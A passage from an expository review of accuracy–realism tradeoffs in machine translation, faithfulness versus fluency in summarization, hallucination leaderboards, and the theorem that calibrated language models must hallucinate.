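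The example is persuasive, but it concerns a single sentence, and Flamich and colleagues note that their theory does not define naturalness for single sentences. People do occasionally write "my female teacher", so a system that wrote it once would be almost impossible to detect. But a system that wrote it for every *Lehrerin* would use the phrase far more often than English writers do, and that excess would add to the distance between Q̄ and R.

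The example also depends on a stricter definition of accuracy than the usual metrics use. If the human reference is "My teacher is nice", BLEU and chrF give that wording a perfect score, so by those metrics the most natural translation is also the most accurate. Flamich and colleagues say they know of no metric that explicitly checks distinctions such as the teacher's gender. In a longer text, a translator can often convey the gender without awkwardness by calling the teacher "she" in the next sentence.

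The argument doesn't establish how severe the conflict is for a given pair of languages. Flamich and colleagues expect it to be mild between closely related languages such as Spanish and Catalan, and stronger between distant ones such as Hungarian and Swahili.

### A curve from 1,024 candidates

Nobody can search through all possible systems to find A(N), so Flamich and colleagues approximated it. They used the English–German test set from the 2024 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which compares translation systems every year. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, generate 1,024 candidate translations of each source text. They measured accuracy with chrF in one experiment and Comet in another. They measured naturalness by comparing the translations' average log-probability per token under Gemma 2, a smaller Google model, with the average for 20,000 entries from German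 news.

They then chose one candidate for each source text, the one with the highest value of

accuracy + β × average log-probability per token,

and averaged both scores over the test set. Repeating this for values of β from 0.0001 to 10,000 produced a curve. For both chrF and Comet it was concave and fell as naturalness rose, which they take as confirmation of the theorem.

However, choosing the candidate with the highest weighted sum of two scores traces a concave curve that never rises, whatever the candidates are. The data determine only the curve's length. It would have been a single point if the most accurate candidate had also been the most probable one every time. With 1,024 candidates and two different scores, such consistent agreement would be surprising even if accuracy and naturalness had no deeper conflict.

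The naturalness score is also a weak substitute for a distance between distributions, because it compares two averages, and very different collections of text can have the same average. A system that gave the same German sentence for every input would have a distance of zero from the news corpus if that sentence had the corpus's average log-probability. The experiment therefore measures likelihood under a language model more than distributional realism.

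Flamich and colleagues note that their curve makes the achievable region look larger than it is, because they chose each candidate after comparing it with the reference, which a real translator can't do. Similarly, someone who calls a coin toss after seeing the coin is right every time instead of half the time. In general, the average of the maximum is at least the maximum of the average. The curve is therefore a guaranteed limit only for systems that choose from the same 1,024 candidates, since a better model might produce translations that are not among them.

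All the systems in the WMT comparison fell below the curve, and those that human judges preferred were closer to it. Because the curve is optimistic, it doesn't show how much room for improvement these systems had.

### Human ratings of real systems

WMT also collects human ratings under a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics, in which annotators mark each error in a translation and record its type and severity. Flamich and colleagues used these errors to give each system two scores, one based on adequacy errors, such as omissions and mistranslations, and one based on fluency errors, such as bad grammar and awkward style.

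Adequacy and fluency rose together among the weaker systems, but among the strongest, higher adequacy went with lower fluency, most clearly in English–German and Japanese–Chinese. Unbabel's system had the best automatic scores, and Flamich and colleagues say it was clearly optimized for Comet. Human judges rated its adequacy highly but its fluency less so, and they preferred some other systems overall. Flamich and colleagues say this tradeoff also explains why training a system to raise its BLEU score improves fluency at first but can harm it later. When they plotted automatic scores against human fluency ratings, Comet and similar neural scores kept rising with fluency for longer than BLEU and chrF did.

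Part of this pattern follows from the definition of a frontier. The frontier consists of the systems that no other system beats on both adequacy and fluency, so a frontier system with higher adequacy than another must have lower fluency. Fifteen systems with randomly assigned scores would also have such a frontier. The fluency scores also come from annotators judging individual translations, so they measure judged plausibility, which the theorem doesn't cover.

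*Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) compares every pair of systems, not only the best ones, within each of five sets of WMT ratings from 2023 and 2024. In 330 of the 463 pairs, the same system was better in both adequacy and fluency. In the other 133, or 29%, one system was more adequate and the other more fluent. This share ranged from 26% to 33% across the sets. It would be about half if the two qualities were unrelated, so on the whole they still go together. Shayegh and colleagues acknowledge that some of the disagreements may come from noise in the ratings.

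An automatic metric that gives each system a single score must match either the adequacy ranking or the fluency ranking in such a pair. The overall human score matched the adequacy ranking in 86% of the pairs, largely because the variance in adequacy across systems was about three times the variance in fluency. Comet matched the adequacy ranking in 67% of the pairs and MetricX in 64%. The average log-probability under Gemma 3, which is computed without the source text, matched the fluency ranking in 62%.

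How often adequacy and fluency disagree depends on which translations make up a system. Shayegh and colleagues regrouped the same translations into artificial systems. One had the most adequate translation of every source text, the next had the second most adequate, and so on. They built a similar series for fluency. Adequacy and fluency disagreed on 49% to 71% of the pairs after this regrouping. It also changed which automatic scores looked best. On the original pairs, CometKiwi 22 XXL, which leans strongly toward adequacy, agreed with the overall human ranking 88.9% of the time, and a version of MetricX agreed 86.2% of the time. With the artificial systems, MetricX agreed 83.3% of the time and CometKiwi 80.5%.

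Artificial systems may behave unlike anything a developer would build. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, therefore keep the real systems and give them different weights. Their parameter is the share of adequacy in the combined variance of the two scores,

β = Var(adequacy) / (Var(adequacy) + Var(fluency)),

and their algorithm finds the most even weights that produce a chosen β. In the Chinese–English data from 2023, the ranking of several automatic scores changed repeatedly as β varied. In the English–German data from 2024 it stayed much the same. Some collections, such as Japanese–Chinese from 2024, allowed little adjustment because few of the systems differed mainly in fluency.

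Shayegh and Kazemi also found that a fixed balance did not make the rankings stable when one system was removed from the comparison. They cite Flamich and colleagues as having proved that adequacy and fluency "genuinely trade off". This claim goes further than the theorem, which doesn't concern human ratings of fluency and shows a conflict only if the premise about R is added.

### Why good translations seem to conflict

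In *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024) had already asked why some researchers describe accuracy and fluency as competing goals while others find them almost indistinguishable. They attribute the disagreement to Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship found within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Translations of easy source texts tend to be both accurate and fluent, and translations of hard ones tend to be worse on both counts, so accuracy and fluency rise together over a whole corpus. Among translations of a single text, they can still move in opposite directions.

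In one example from Lim and colleagues, WMT systems translated "I issued you a refund of the book" into German in several ways. They scored the translations for accuracy and fluency using human error ratings, with a maximum score of 25.

| German verb | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| *gab* ("gave") | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| *habe … ausgestellt* ("have issued") | 24.3 | 24.7 |
| *stellte … aus* ("issued") | 25.0 | 23.0 |

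"Gave" is natural but less exact than "issued". *Stellte … aus* is exact, but German speakers typically use that tense only in formal writing.

Lim and colleagues explain the pattern with Bayes' rule. For a source x and a translation y,

log p(y|x) = log p(x|y) + log p(y) − log p(x).

One can treat p(x|y), the probability of recovering the source x from the translation y, as a measure of accuracy, and p(y), the probability of the translation by itself, as a measure of fluency. By Bayes' rule, their product equals p(y|x)p(x). A translator chooses among good translations, for which p(y|x) is close to its maximum, and p(x) is fixed because the source is given. The product of accuracy and fluency is therefore nearly constant among these translations, so one can't rise much unless the other falls.

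Lim and colleagues tested this with probabilities from NLLB-200, a multilingual translation model. The data came from 15 studies of human translators, a corpus of Russian learners' translations, and WMT systems. In all three collections, accuracy and fluency were negatively correlated among translations of the same source text for most source texts, more often than when the pairings were shuffled at random. Over each whole collection, the correlation was positive, between 0.63 and 0.69. Length probably accounts for part of that, because longer texts have lower probabilities.

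Human ratings gave a similar result. In the WMT data, the correlation was negative for most source texts but 0.39 over the whole collection. In the learners' translations, it was again negative for most texts but close to zero overall. However, the strength of the conflict in the model's probabilities was essentially uncorrelated with its strength in the human ratings, so the two measures can't both be measuring the same property of a source text.

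The explanation from Bayes' rule also limits what the finding can prove. If an employer hires everyone whose test scores in French and physics add up to about 150, the two scores will be negatively correlated among the employees, even if knowing French doesn't make anyone worse at physics. A negative correlation among good translations can arise in the same way. The translator has to choose between the available candidates, but a better candidate with both qualities may still exist. In the German example, *habe … ausgestellt* loses one point in total, while each of the others loses two.

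These results also depend on how errors are divided between accuracy and fluency. Lim and colleagues count a wrong technical term as an accuracy error, while Flamich and colleagues count a term that is inappropriate for its context as a fluency error. Shayegh and Kazemi warn that a different division would change the scores.

### Realistic overall or for each input

The detector in Flamich and colleagues' theory has only the translations. A detector that also has the source texts can apply a stricter test by checking whether the system translates each text as people would. Whether a conflict exists can depend entirely on whether the detector has the sources.

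Finnish has one pronoun, *hän*, for both "he" and "she". Suppose a system translates Finnish hospital stories and army stories into English, and nothing in the stories reveals the person's sex. In this invented example, human translators write "she" 70% of the time and "he" 30% in the hospital stories, and the figures are reversed in the army stories. A translation counts as right if its pronoun matches the one in a reference drawn at random from the human translations.

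The most accurate system always chooses the likelier pronoun, "she" in hospital stories and "he" in army stories, and is right 70% of the time. If the two kinds of story are equally common, half of its pronouns are "she" and half are "he", as in the human translations. A detector that doesn't see the sources therefore can't tell the system's translations from human ones, so the most accurate system is also perfectly realistic overall.

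Now suppose that hospital stories make up 60% of the texts. The human share of "she" is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%, while the system writes "she" 60% of the time. To be perfectly realistic, it must change "she" to "he" in 6% of all texts, all of them hospital stories. Each change lowers the chance of being right from 70% to 30%, so overall accuracy falls by 0.06 × 0.4 = 0.024, from 70% to 67.6%. If the system may be at distance P from the human proportions, its best accuracy is 0.676 + 0.4P, up to 70% at P = 0.06.

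A small change in the mix breaks the match at equal shares, so it is the kind of coincidence that Blau and Michaeli rule out with the word "stably."

A detector that has the source texts can distinguish the system from human translators even when the shares are equal. The system writes "she" in every hospital story, while human translators do so 70% of the time. From one translation of a hospital story, the detector can tell whether a human or the system produced it with 65% accuracy. With ten, its accuracy can reach nearly 99%, because human translators would write "she" all ten times in fewer than 3% of cases.

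To satisfy this detector, the system must write "she" in 70% of hospital stories and 30% of army stories, which is posterior sampling. The system's pronoun then matches the reference's if both are the more likely one or both are the less likely one, which happens with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%.

| Requirement | Accuracy with equal shares | Accuracy with a 60–40 split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
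| Perfect realism overall | 70% | 67.6% |
| Perfect realism for each kind of story | 58% | 58% |

Realism for each input also needs a different standard. The system must match human translations of the particular source. This standard depends on the source by definition, so it conflicts with Flamich and colleagues' principle that naturalness should be independent of the source language. But it avoids the difficulty with baseball, because it compares the system with people who translated the same stories.

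### Sampling at most doubles the error

In the pronoun example, posterior sampling raises the error rate from 30% to 42%. When each answer is either right or wrong, a short proof shows that posterior sampling at most doubles the smallest possible error rate.

For a given input, let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities of the possible answers, with p₁ the largest. The correct answer is a random draw from this distribution. The best system always gives the most probable answer, so its error rate is

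e = 1 − p₁.

A system that samples from the same distribution agrees with the correct answer with probability p₁² + p₂² + …, which is at least p₁². Its error rate is therefore at most

1 − p₁² = (1 − p₁)(1 + p₁) = e(2 − e) ≤ 2e.

The inequality holds for every input, so it also holds for the average over all inputs. Sampling is realistic for each input and therefore overall. Requiring perfect realism, whether for each input or only overall, thus at most doubles the smallest possible error rate.

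With only two possible answers, the error under sampling is exactly 2e(1 − e). If e is 1%, sampling raises the error to 1.98%, which is almost double but less than one percentage point higher. If e is 25%, sampling raises it to 37.5%, and this increase of 12.5 points is the largest possible with two answers. With any number of answers, the increase is at most e(1 − e), which never exceeds 25 points. If ten translations are equally common, always giving the same one and choosing at random are both wrong 90% of the time, so sampling for realism adds no error.

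The bound fails if the realism standard differs from the distribution of correct answers. For example, the translator of baseball stories can have an error rate of zero, so the bound, which is twice that rate, is also zero. But to match the German corpus perfectly, it would have to mistranslate at least 19% of its texts. Sampling from the human translations doesn't help, because they also contain too much baseball. Flamich and colleagues' preferred standard therefore makes a conflict more likely and removes the limit on its size.

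Research on compression has found the same doubling when realism is judged relative to the input. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff Based on the Conditional-Distribution Perception Measure* (Salehkalaibar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) requires the decompressed data to be realistic given each compressed message, not just on average over all messages. Perfect realism then forces the decoder to sample from the originals consistent with the message. The smallest achievable squared error is exactly twice what it would be at the same number of bits without the realism requirement.

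Their result for a long sequence of fair coin tosses agrees with the pronoun example. If a code has so few bits that at least 30% of the recovered tosses must be wrong, requiring perfect realism raises this minimum to 42%, as given by the formula 2e(1 − e) with e = 0.3. The weaker requirement of overall realism raises it just as much here because, as in the Gaussian case, the requirement applies to the entire sequence and the encoder and decoder share no random numbers.

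### The same choice in a working translator

In *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020) compared searching for the most probable translation with random sampling, using neural models of an older, convolutional design. With the same fully trained model, search scored 14 BLEU points higher than sampling.

The searched translations were less realistic. A simple classifier that used word frequencies could tell them from human translations with more than 60% accuracy, but it couldn't distinguish sampled translations from human ones. A stronger classifier based on the language model BERT did better on both, though it was also less accurate on the sampled translations. Both classifiers received only the translations, without the source texts, so these tests measure overall realism.

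Search also overused pronouns of the more common gender. To compare the methods at equal accuracy, Roberts and colleagues stopped training one German–English model after a third of a pass through the data, so that with search it had the same BLEU score as the fully trained model with sampling. Where the human translation had "she", sampling recovered it 35% of the time and search 4%. For "her", the figures were 33% and 2%. Search recovered male pronouns more often than sampling did, and it never replaced a male pronoun with a female one.

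Because the model used with search had much less training, these differences can't all be due to search. But Roberts and colleagues also compared search and sampling on fully trained models and found a shift in the same direction. Translations into English moved toward male pronouns, which were more common in the training data. Translations into German moved toward *sie*, which is more common than *er* because it can mean "she", "they" or "you".

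## Summarization, where the source is in view

A summarizer has the whole document, while a restoration algorithm works without the original picture and a translator works without the reference translation. Whether the summarizer still lacks information depends on what its output has to match.

If a summary is judged against a particular human-written reference, the article doesn't contain all the information needed to match it. Two editors with the same article will pick different facts and words, and nothing in the article shows which editor wrote the reference. The arguments about translation therefore also apply to summarizers judged by scores such as ROUGE, which counts the word sequences that a summary shares with a reference.

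Source faithfulness depends only on the article and the summary, both of which the system has, and not on a hidden reference. For a document x, let F(x) be the set of texts containing only claims that x supports. A system's unfaithfulness is the probability that its output is outside F(x). Every text in F(x) has zero distortion, the minimum, just as every coloring of the black-and-white photograph did when only brightness counted.

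F(x) also contains fluent text, because a system can copy. A program that returns the first three sentences of an article adds nothing to the source, and its prose is as good as the journalist's. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, concede that a model could technically avoid hallucinations on their test by copying part or all of an article. A summary made of copied sentences can still be false, for example if "He denied the charge" ends up after a sentence about a different man. Copying an unbroken opening passage mostly avoids this.

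No general theorem can therefore show that a summary must be either unfaithful or badly written. Realism is a separate matter, since a detector could easily tell a program that copies from people who paraphrase. Suppose that a share r of human summaries contain something the document doesn't support. By the earlier bound on event rates, the closest that a system with unfaithfulness of at most b can come to the human distribution is

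f(b) = max(r − b, 0).

Faithfulness and realism therefore conflict only if r is positive.

### Unsupported claims in reference summaries

XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, was long a standard dataset for training summarizers. Each summary is the article's opening sentence, and the summarizer receives only the rest of the article. Journalists often put facts in the opening that they don't repeat, so many summaries contain facts that the summarizer's input doesn't support.

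In 2020, Maynez and colleagues had annotators check summaries of 500 XSum articles and found unsupported or contradicted content in 76.9% of the references. The four neural systems in the study, all trained on XSum references and now long obsolete, had rates between 73.1% and 79.3%. The bound implies that a system indistinguishable from the XSum references would need the same 76.9% rate. If a system never produced such content, its distance from the references would be at least 0.769, and a detector with access to the articles could tell its summaries from the references at least 88% of the time.

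The similar rates don't prove that the systems learned the behavior from the references, because weak systems also make their own mistakes. Misstatements of the article's content were more common in their summaries than in the references.

Journalists also have information that may not be in the article. A reporter who opens with an accident victim's age knows it, but a system that has learned to open with an age has to produce one without evidence if the article doesn't mention it. The premise of lost information applies again here, since a realistic summary has to include a fact that is missing from the input. Maynez and colleagues found that more than 90% of the systems' unsupported additions were false.

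A developer can escape this conflict by changing the target. Discarding every reference with unsupported content brings r down to zero, and many developers now prompt a general-purpose model instead of training one to imitate references. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had four language models summarize XSum articles and used GPT-4o to mark unfaithful passages. GPT-4o marked at least one passage in 70% of the summaries by Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, but in only 25% of those by the larger Llama 3.1 8B. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 2020 figures because a language model did the marking, but the gap between the two models shows that the articles alone don't determine the rate.

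Huang and colleagues cite several studies in which reviewers preferred summaries by language models to the standard references. Matching the references would make summaries less faithful, apparently without making them more convincing.

### The pressure to paraphrase

People usually want a summary in new words, but each rewording can change the meaning. A system can raise its faithfulness score just by copying more of the source. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2022) therefore asked how much of the reported progress in faithfulness came from copying.

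As a control, they sorted the training examples into four groups by how much of each reference's wording came from the source, and trained the same kind of model on each group. Models trained on heavily copied references copied more and made fewer errors. They plotted the results as a curve of faithfulness against abstractiveness, which is how far a summary's wording departs from the source. A new method is an improvement only if it lies above the curve at its level of abstractiveness.

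Suppose, with invented figures, that a method raises the share of faithful summaries from 80% to 88% and the share of copied words from 70% to 85%. If a control model, simply trained on more extractive examples, produces 90% faithful summaries when it copies 85% of its words, the method is worse than the control.

Ladhak and colleagues found that neither their baseline nor several recent methods for improving faithfulness consistently beat the control. They then trained a selector to choose, from summaries with different amounts of copying, one that was both faithful and abstractive. In human evaluations on two datasets, the selected summaries were more faithful and more abstractive than the baseline's, and more faithful than the control at the same level of abstractiveness.

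This is possible because a model may paraphrase one article accurately and garble another, so a selector can use copying only for the articles that need it.

The control curve shows how one kind of model performed after different training. It is not strictly a frontier, since a better system lies above it. No proof supports it, and there is good reason to doubt that one exists. A careful editor can reword an article without adding anything, so F(x) contains many abstractive summaries.

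### What a length limit forces

A short summary has to leave things out, but omission doesn't violate source faithfulness, which only rules out unsupported content. So a length limit makes some distortion unavoidable only if the distortion measure also counts omissions.

In *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization*, Gong, Sur and colleagues (2026) use such a measure. They break a document into assertions and write questions that each assertion answers. If a summary helps answer k of N questions, its distortion is N − k. Its rate, a term from compression, is its length in words. In the simplest case, with one question per assertion, the shortest summary that answers k questions consists of the k shortest assertions. With assertions of 5, 8, 10, 12 and 15 words, answering three questions takes 23 words and answering all five takes 50. Each further question takes at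 least as many words as the one before, so the ideal curve of distortion against length falls steeply at first and then flattens.

This minimum follows from the definitions only if no assertion answers another's questions. A single sentence that answered two questions could allow a lower value.

In the experiments, GPT-5.2 wrote questions about long English passages, various models summarized the passages at increasing lengths, and GPT-4.1-mini tried to answer the questions from the summaries. Larger models generally made better use of extra words. In summaries under about 300 words, the small models GPT-5 nano and GPT-4.1-mini did about as well as the larger ones. Beyond 500 words, the small models gained little, and at some lengths GPT-4.1-mini's longer summaries led to more wrong answers than its shorter ones.

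Gong and colleagues suggest that hallucinations or inconsistencies in the longer summaries may have caused the model answering the questions to make mistakes. This is a conjecture, because the measure counts wrong answers whether they result from a missing fact or a false one. They also report that smaller models often failed to write summaries of the requested length.

Another uncertainty is that the questions were multiple-choice, so a model may guess the answer without the summary. Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) found this problem with their own questions in *MaxIM*. A model with no summary picked the right option 67.5% of the time. After they rewrote the wrong options to be less obviously wrong, it was right 27.6% of the time, close to the 25% expected from random guessing.

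Jeong and colleagues study a summarizer that reads a long text piece by piece and keeps a running summary of at most K tokens, which are words or parts of words. It doesn't get to reread earlier pieces. Let H be everything it has read and Y the answers that someone will later need. The mutual information I(Y;H) measures how much the text reveals about those answers. They prove that the amount missing from the summary is at least

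I(Y;H) − K log V − log 2,

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The proof counts the possible summaries. There are at most 2V^K texts of up to K tokens, so a summary can carry at most K log V + log 2 of information, and anything beyond that disappears.

With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, for example, each token carries at most 16 bits, and a summary of up to 100 tokens carries at most 1,601 bits. If the text holds 2,000 bits that matter for the answers, the summary loses at least 399 of them.

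This theorem is about omission, and a summary that loses those 399 bits can still be entirely true. But anyone who has to answer from the summary alone is in the same position as the restoration algorithm, because they can't see the source.

The experiments show that summaries can omit a lot and still contain few false claims. Jeong and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash condense scientific papers into 500 tokens, in as many as 25 steps. With prompting alone, only 0.50% of the claims in the final summaries contradicted or distorted the paper, but the summaries left out so much that a model answering questions from them declined to answer 68.1% of the time. After training with the MaxIM method, that rate fell to 32.0%. The average number of supported claims per summary rose from 33 to 54, and the share of contradicted or distorted claims rose to 1.06%.

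A length limit that is too high may cause a different problem. If the summarizer is rewarded only for helping to answer the later questions, and those need only part of the allowed length, the rest of the summary doesn't affect its reward. Jeong and colleagues argue that a language model will tend to fill that space with fluent, likely text that the source doesn't support.

Jeong and colleagues prove a narrower claim. They divide the summary into a useful part and a filler part, and assume that once the useful part is known, the filler carries no further information about the source or the answers. Adding such filler leaves the reward unchanged and makes the summary less grounded. But the reward would also stay the same if the summarizer stopped early or filled the space with true details. They argue, but do not prove, that the summarizer will invent something instead because of its earlier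 training on fluent text.

Their remedy is to add a second reward for mutual information between each new summary and its source text. They prove that high mutual information limits how often the summarizer can ignore its input. But it doesn't guarantee truth, because a summarizer that swapped every "yes" and "no" would keep all the information and get every answer wrong. In practice, a separate model trained on good summaries estimates this reward and would probably penalize such reversals.

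Training without the second reward gave mixed results. As the argument predicts, the share of contradicted or distorted claims in summaries of conversations was higher without it (6.48%) than with it (4.27%). In summaries of scientific papers, the share was lower without it (0.56%) than with it (1.06%). This may be because a paper states its contents openly, whereas the model had to infer what the user wanted when summarizing conversations. The comparison varied the reward rather than the length allowance, so it tests the argument about spare room only indirectly.

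### How often current models add unsupported claims

Nothing discussed so far forces a model to make unsupported claims when it has the document and no faulty references to imitate, but models still do so. Vectara, a company that sells hallucination-detection software, runs a widely used ranking of models by how often they make such claims. It relaunched the ranking in late 2025 with more than 7,700 articles, up from about 1,000, some as long as 32,000 tokens. Vectara prompts each model to use only the information in the passage and to keep the summary no longer than 20% of the passage. A detection model called HHEM then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Vectara excludes refusals from the hallucination rate and reports them separately.

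Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at the relaunch, 3.3%. The newer and far more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1, which can all write out reasoning before they answer, exceeded 10%. Rates were higher for long articles and complex ones, such as technical manuals. These figures describe the models of 2025, and stronger models have appeared since.

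A rate per summary also depends on how much each summary contains. If every claim has an independent 1% chance of being unsupported, a summary with 10 claims has a 9.6% chance of containing at least one error, and a summary with 30 claims has a 26% chance. A model that writes fuller summaries can therefore rank lower even if each of its claims is no more likely to be unsupported. Vectara publishes average summary lengths, which help readers judge this effect.

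Detector errors matter most near the top of the ranking. A detector that wrongly flagged 3% of faithful summaries would give a model whose summaries were all faithful a hallucination rate of 3%, close to the leader's score. Vectara's ranking uses a commercial version of HHEM, but Tamber and colleagues tested the free version on four collections with human labels. When it judged whole summaries, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries, was between 52.6% and 76.6%. Guessing would give 50%.

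The lowest of those scores came from *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a deliberately difficult collection. It contains summaries by ten models of 75 passages, chosen because popular detectors had disagreed about their summaries. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists, marked the unsupported parts. The best detector reached a balanced accuracy of 62.31%. The task was hard for people too, and in some batches the annotators' independent labels agreed no better than chance. Agreement improved greatly after they discussed their differences.

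GPT-4o had the lowest rate of "unwanted" hallucinations, 40%, and Qwen2.5-7B had the highest, 73%. Bao and colleagues selected hard cases, so we can infer little from these figures about ordinary use.

Bao and colleagues call an addition "benign" if the passage doesn't support it but it is true or sensible enough for a reader to accept or welcome. In 21% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries, a benign addition was the worst fault. Claude tied for third place among the ten models when only unwanted hallucinations counted, but came seventh when every kind counted. This is a real conflict between source faithfulness and judged plausibility, since a reader may prefer a summary with a helpful fact that the source lacks. The conflict depends on the reader's taste, however, because someone who wants only the document's contents has no reason to prefer the addition.

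Tamber and colleagues used the FaithBench labels to build a better detector, FaithJudge. They give OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini the article, the summary to be checked, and other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the hallucinations. FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84% on the clear-cut FaithBench cases, compared with 68.8% for the best method without such examples. It missed 74 of 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 faithful ones.

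The FaithJudge ranking also covers question answering and descriptions of businesses written from structured data. The rates for summaries alone, calculated from its counts, are higher. The FaithBench passages, which make up about a third of the summaries, account for some of this difference.

| Model | Hallucination rate, all tasks | Summaries only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6% | 14.4% |
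| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.2% | 14.0% |
| o3-mini | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| GPT-4o | 15.9% | 19.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.0% | 22.5% |

Reasoning models do well here, unlike in Vectara's ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest overall rate, and o3-mini beats GPT-4o. Although o3-mini was also the judge, it still did well when Gemini 2.0 Flash judged instead. In a later list, the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports a rate of 9.78% for a version of DeepSeek-R1, again lower than GPT-4o's.

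The two rankings use different articles, tasks and detectors, and neither compares the same model with and without reasoning, so they can't establish whether reasoning makes summaries less faithful. They show that a newer model isn't always more faithful. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the older Flash-Lite in Vectara's ranking, and GPT-4o was not clearly better than GPT-3.5 Turbo in FaithJudge's.

Both rankings also leave fluency unmeasured, so they can't reveal whether the more faithful models write worse.

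### Training for faithfulness

Training experiments can test this more directly by measuring faithfulness and fluency before and after a change. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on pairs of summaries. Each pair contained a reference summary and a copy in which a language model had replaced names and other details with false ones and reworded some sentences to include unsupported information. The training raised the probability of the reference relative to its corrupted copy. A language model rated the fluency of the resulting summaries.

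| Model size (parameters) | Faithfulness, before and after | Fluency, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72, 0.77 | 3.92, 3.91 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81, 0.86 | 4.45, 4.44 |
| 3 billion | 0.91, 0.93 | 4.68, 4.71 |
| 7 billion | 0.95, 0.96 | 4.73, 4.85 |

Faithfulness rose at every model size, and fluency stayed almost the same or improved. The two largest models gained as much in faithfulness from ordinary training on the references alone. For the smallest model, replacing details alone left faithfulness at 0.71, slightly below where it started, but also rewording a little of the text raised it to 0.77. Lakara and colleagues warn that if the corrupted summaries differ too much in style from the references, the model may learn the references' style instead of their faithfulness. A comparison at equal levels of copying, like that of Ladhak and colleagues, would show whether some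 of the gain came from copying more.

Cruder training can damage fluency. Huang and colleagues tried three ways of making marked hallucinations less likely, and all three raised faithfulness on two of three automatic measures. One of them, gradient ascent, directly lowers the probability of the marked words. It helped slightly when these words had a weight of 1% in training, but at higher weights it could leave the model unable to write coherent text. Unlikelihood training, which lowers the same probability with a different formula, still improved faithfulness at a weight of 70%. The loss of coherence therefore came from the training method, not from any need to trade fluency for faithfulness.

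## Question answering about facts the training data cannot settle

A chatbot that answers a question without searching the web has only what it retained from training, whereas a summarizer can check its claims against the article it is summarizing. Sometimes the training data never contained the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

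*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proved that good statistical prediction can itself lead to factual errors. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. If its probabilities then match the frequencies in human text in a particular sense, called calibration, it must produce falsehoods at a rate that can be estimated from the training data, even if the data contain no errors. The conflict is between factual accuracy and calibration, which is a weaker requirement than distributional realism.

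### A world of arbitrary facts

The theorem is about arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. Kalai and Vempala's example is a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because of the good reviews. Nobody who missed the post could work out what she ate. But anyone who knows the rule for comparing numbers can tell that 572 is less than 120,523, even if nobody has ever written it down. A model can learn rules like this too, so the theorem doesn't predict errors in arithmetic.

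Let Y be a large, finite set of arbitrary statements. A randomly chosen world fixes which statements are true and the frequency p(y) with which people write each statement y. People write only true statements, and every true statement has some chance of appearing. The training data are n documents drawn independently from p, each containing at most one statement. A learning algorithm receives these documents but not p, and produces a model that generates each statement y with probability g(y). The hallucination rate is g(H), the total probability that the model assigns to the set H of false statements.

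The world has to be random, because somebody could write an algorithm with all the true statements built in for any single world, but no algorithm can have the right statements built in for most worlds.

Kalai and Vempala make two main assumptions. The first is that false statements vastly outnumber true ones, which is reasonable for lunches, since for each one Wilkins ate there are thousands she didn't. The second is that, given the training data, every statement missing from the data has the same chance of being true and the same expected frequency.

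### Estimating what the data missed

Let U be the set of statements absent from the training data. The missing mass p(U) is the chance that the next document people write will contain one of them. Calculating it directly requires knowing p. In 1953 I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, published a way to estimate it from the data by dividing the number of statements that appear exactly once by the number of documents.

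Suppose ten documents contain fact A three times, B and C twice each, and D, E and F once each. Three facts appear only once, so the estimated missing mass is 3/10.

We can see why this works by setting aside one of the ten documents at random. Its fact is missing from the other nine exactly when it appears only once in the ten. The average share of documents whose fact appears only once therefore equals the average missing mass after nine documents. In a large collection, one document more or less hardly changes the missing mass. The error of the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of documents.

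### Calibration and the bound

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala adapt this idea to models that generate text. They group the statements to which the model gives equal probability. The model is calibrated if, in every group, the total probability it gives the statements equals the total frequency with which people write them. A calibrated model can therefore give a false statement the same probability as a true one.

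For example, suppose people write statement A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, while C and D are false. All three of these models are calibrated.

| Model | A | B | C | D | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches people exactly | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Treats B, C and D alike | 60% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| Treats all four alike | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

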